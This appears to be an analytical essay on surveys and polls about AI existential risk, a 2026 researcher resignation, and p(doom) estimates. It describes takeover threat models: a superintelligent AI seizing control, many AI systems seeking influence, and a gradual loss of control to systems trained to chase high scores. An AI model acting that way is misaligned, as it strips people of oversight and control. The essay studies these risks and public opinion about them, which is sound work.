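A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They could write whatever they liked. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes how the team then sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 50 categories. These are the ones closest to the four stories:

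| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Malicious use was the most common worry. But few respondents described a particular use, so we can't tell how many were thinking of mass murder and how many of scams. Likewise, someone who worries about jobs may not expect the economy to collapse. There is no separate category for an AI that condemns humanity. One respondent dismissed a Skynet-like scenario and worried instead about how people use much "stupider" AI for their own benefit.

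The shares for all 50 categories add up to about 137%, so many answers must have counted under more than one. The last four rows of the table could therefore cover up to 10.4% of the answers, about as many as malicious use. Karanam calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction. They do correct the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but the team didn't ask how likely the researchers think it is.

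In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, it invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 took part. Half of the participants answered 5% or more.

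Both surveys could be right if, for example, 1,000 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but 34 of them fear extinction most and the other 966 worry more about crime, jobs or false information. In answer to an open question, 3.4% would name existential risk. Asked for a probability, the same researchers would give a median of 5%.

Several researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously. Only about 14% of those invited responded, and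 people with strong views may have been more willing to take part.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey, and complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the work, replied that it was important to know whether AI researchers were concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask. That is reasonable, but we can learn less from the answers when the question doesn't specify a mechanism. A researcher who said 5% might have been thinking of a paperclip maker, an engineered virus or a slow loss of influence.

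An older survey, published by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett in 2021, did separate the mechanisms. They asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios.

| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| A single AI system quickly becomes superintelligent and takes over | 16% |
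| Many AI systems seek influence and eventually seize control | 16% |
| Christiano's "whimper", in which people slowly lose control to systems with the wrong targets | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

These shares assume that an existential catastrophe from AI has happened, so they don't give the overall chance of each story. For somebody who thinks the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, a 26% share for war and misuse means a 2.6% chance of a catastrophe from those causes.

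The safety researchers gave about half the probability to losing control and a quarter to war and misuse, while the researchers in the UCL survey mentioned malicious use more often than anything else. People who expect AI to escape control are probably more likely to choose a career in AI safety. The questions also covered harms of different sizes. A chemical attack that killed 10,000 people would count as malicious use in the UCL survey but would be far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

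### Coxon's resignation

Most people had never seen any of these numbers before September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Within two days, his post had over 150 million views.

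Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote in a post that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Newport quotes the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

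Better-known people had said similar things before and reached far fewer readers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who complained about OpenAI's safety culture when he left in 2024. Leike's post had 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better, because by September most Americans opposed new data centres and were annoyed with the industry. Forlini adds that the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI agents going wrong.

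Lichtenberg also suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on the quality of the warning: an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described the process, did not assume that the original claim was false, and a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The 150 million views are therefore evidence that the public was ready to listen, but not that Coxon was right.

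One of the critics' two main charges was that Coxon had been vague. Forlini pointed out that he named no project that companies should stop, proposed no law and published no emails or documents showing managers had ignored a danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected would lead to terrible policy. Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, said Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

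The charge is fair if we judge the post as a threat model. It has a cause (the race to superintelligence) and an ending (everyone dies), but little in between that a regulator could check. But Coxon was complaining that the companies were racing ahead without understanding what they were building, and that complaint doesn't require proof of a particular cover-up. Hubinger, who is in charge of the relevant research at one of the two companies, also supplied some of the missing evidence by confirming in his reply that the company had no plan for the problem.

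The other charge was fear marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or a deliberate attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Coxon said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he himself no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had left after four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI.

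This is a convincing defence of Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. The best defence of Hubinger is the content of his post, since it would be strange for a company to tell investors that it has no plan for controlling its product. Researchers with nothing to sell had also given similar estimates for years.

### What a p(doom) is a probability of

News reports after Coxon's resignation put many p(doom) estimates side by side, though they refer to different outcomes.

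| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction, according to Axios | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if nothing impedes AI development | Median of 70% |

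Sources differ on which outcome Hinton's 10–20% estimate refers to. Axios describes it as the chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg describes it as the chance of an "AI-driven catastrophe", which many people might survive. Amodei's phrase could refer to either of these or to a permanent dictatorship.

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of 89 people before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book, and the audience had chosen to come and had just heard the book's argument, so the 70% figure doesn't show what most people think. The question also asked about the risk if nobody slows AI down, so a person's overall estimate could be lower. Suppose someone believes there is a 70% chance of disaster in that case, a 20% chance that nobody will slow AI down,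 and no danger otherwise. Their overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%.

Axios adds that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An engineer could base the Boeing figure on test flights and past crashes, but there is no such record for superintelligence, so a 10% estimate of p(doom) should change much more with new evidence. The comparison is still fair in one way, because most passengers wouldn't board a plane whose safety nobody could estimate.

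### After Coxon

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in the same week. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Forbes Australia reported that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that people do not know how to control it.

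Both men were describing versions of the disregard story. Christiano worries that training rewards systems for high scores instead of for helping people. His statements are about losing control, and he treats mass death as something that could follow, so they are closer to predictions of disempowerment than of extinction.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, gives one of the clearer sceptical replies. He argues that Hubinger's "AI" means one narrow type of system. An AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely every day. Newport says that OpenAI checked tens of millions of records from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. In his view, the dangerous agents are the ones that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running unsupervised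 for days, and companies should stop building them.

Newport doesn't believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. But he thinks the dangerous type will inevitably cause harm, and compares such agents to horses with Gatling guns mounted on them, let loose in Times Square. So he and Hubinger agree that companies are building something unsafe, and disagree about how bad the result could be.

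His explanation is useful because it replaces a vague fear of "AI" with a list of design choices that people could change. He is probably too optimistic that companies could give up these agents with almost no effect on expected revenue, since customers will pay more for an agent that can finish a long job unsupervised. His argument from uneven abilities also depends on how long the gaps last. Axios notes that AI made large advances in autonomy, hacking and AI research in the year before Coxon resigned.

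### What the public worries about

Three weeks after Coxon's post, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of US adults in a national poll were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

In the same poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. The public put misuse ahead of AI acting on its own, as did the researchers in the UCL survey. The answers don't separate the judgment story from the disregard story, because people who fear Ultron and people who fear the paperclip maker would both have chosen autonomous agents.

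Other polls that autumn had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In another September poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

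In October, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks that run day and night. That fear is common, but few people who share it predict a financial crisis like Citrini's. In March, seven in ten Americans already expected AI to cut jobs (Quinnipiac University, 2026, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

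It would be easy to conclude that nearly three-quarters of Americans believe one of the doom stories. Polls with more demanding questions get much smaller numbers:

| Question | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | September 2026 | 73% |
| Are you concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | March 2026 | 41% |
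| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Is AI one of your two most important issues? | May–June 2026 | 6% |

The 41% comes from a survey by the polling company YouGov, which asked about "a technology" without mentioning AI. In the same survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the poll behind the last two rows, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3.

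Some of the gap between the first row and the others may reflect events over the summer, including the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post. But the last two answers came from the same voters in the same week, so the difference between them must come from the questions. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. They were more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

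This apparent irrationality has several possible explanations. Some people may think extinction is likely but very far away, or that voting can't prevent it. Others may never have thought about the subject and chose an answer that sounded about right. A person can also be "concerned" about a danger they consider improbable, as many passengers are about plane crashes.

### The trend since 2023

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, the figure was 43%. It was 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The warnings therefore did not produce a steady rise in fear for at least the first year and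 a half.

The later rise was mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. The existing disagreement over data centres and President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have contributed, but the trend alone doesn't show the cause. Support for keeping AI under human control is much less partisan, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

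In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. So fear of AI doesn't seem to come mainly from unfamiliarity, although age may explain part of the gap because younger people use AI more. Fewer people thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity (44%) than thought the same of nuclear weapons (70%) or a world war (67%).

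### Do doom stories crowd out other worries?

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues cite a Guardian headline from October 2023 that called AI doomsday warnings "a distraction from the danger it already poses". Van Erven similarly thought the AI Impacts survey could serve as a smokescreen.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated how concerned they were about various risks. If stories of catastrophe distract people from other risks, participants who read the catastrophe headlines should have become less concerned about problems such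 as bias and misinformation.

Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Throughout, they were much more worried about the immediate harms than about extinction. Concern about one danger apparently doesn't have to reduce concern about another.

Governments and research funders do have fixed budgets. If a regulator has 100 inspectors and assigns 60 of them to extinction risks, only 40 remain for everything else, even if every inspector cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured people's reactions to only a few headlines, so they don't show how years of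 such stories might affect people.

Campaigners have a different complaint, which is that extinction stories don't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing for the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, give three reasons:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths.
- They underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people expect much less.
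- They can't easily connect the end of humanity with anything in their own lives.

In their message tests, concern rose when the subject was closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health. These tests show which messages raise concern, not which dangers are most likely. Their paper also came out in November 2025, ten months before a post about extinction reached more than 150 million views.

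More recent tests suggest that people listen to the extinction story when something familiar comes first. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an argument for safety rules that worked with every group. The argument began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face attack and finally to catastrophe. The groups were too small to measure national opinion, but Americans had encountered the subjects in much the same order by the time Coxon posted his warning a few weeks later.
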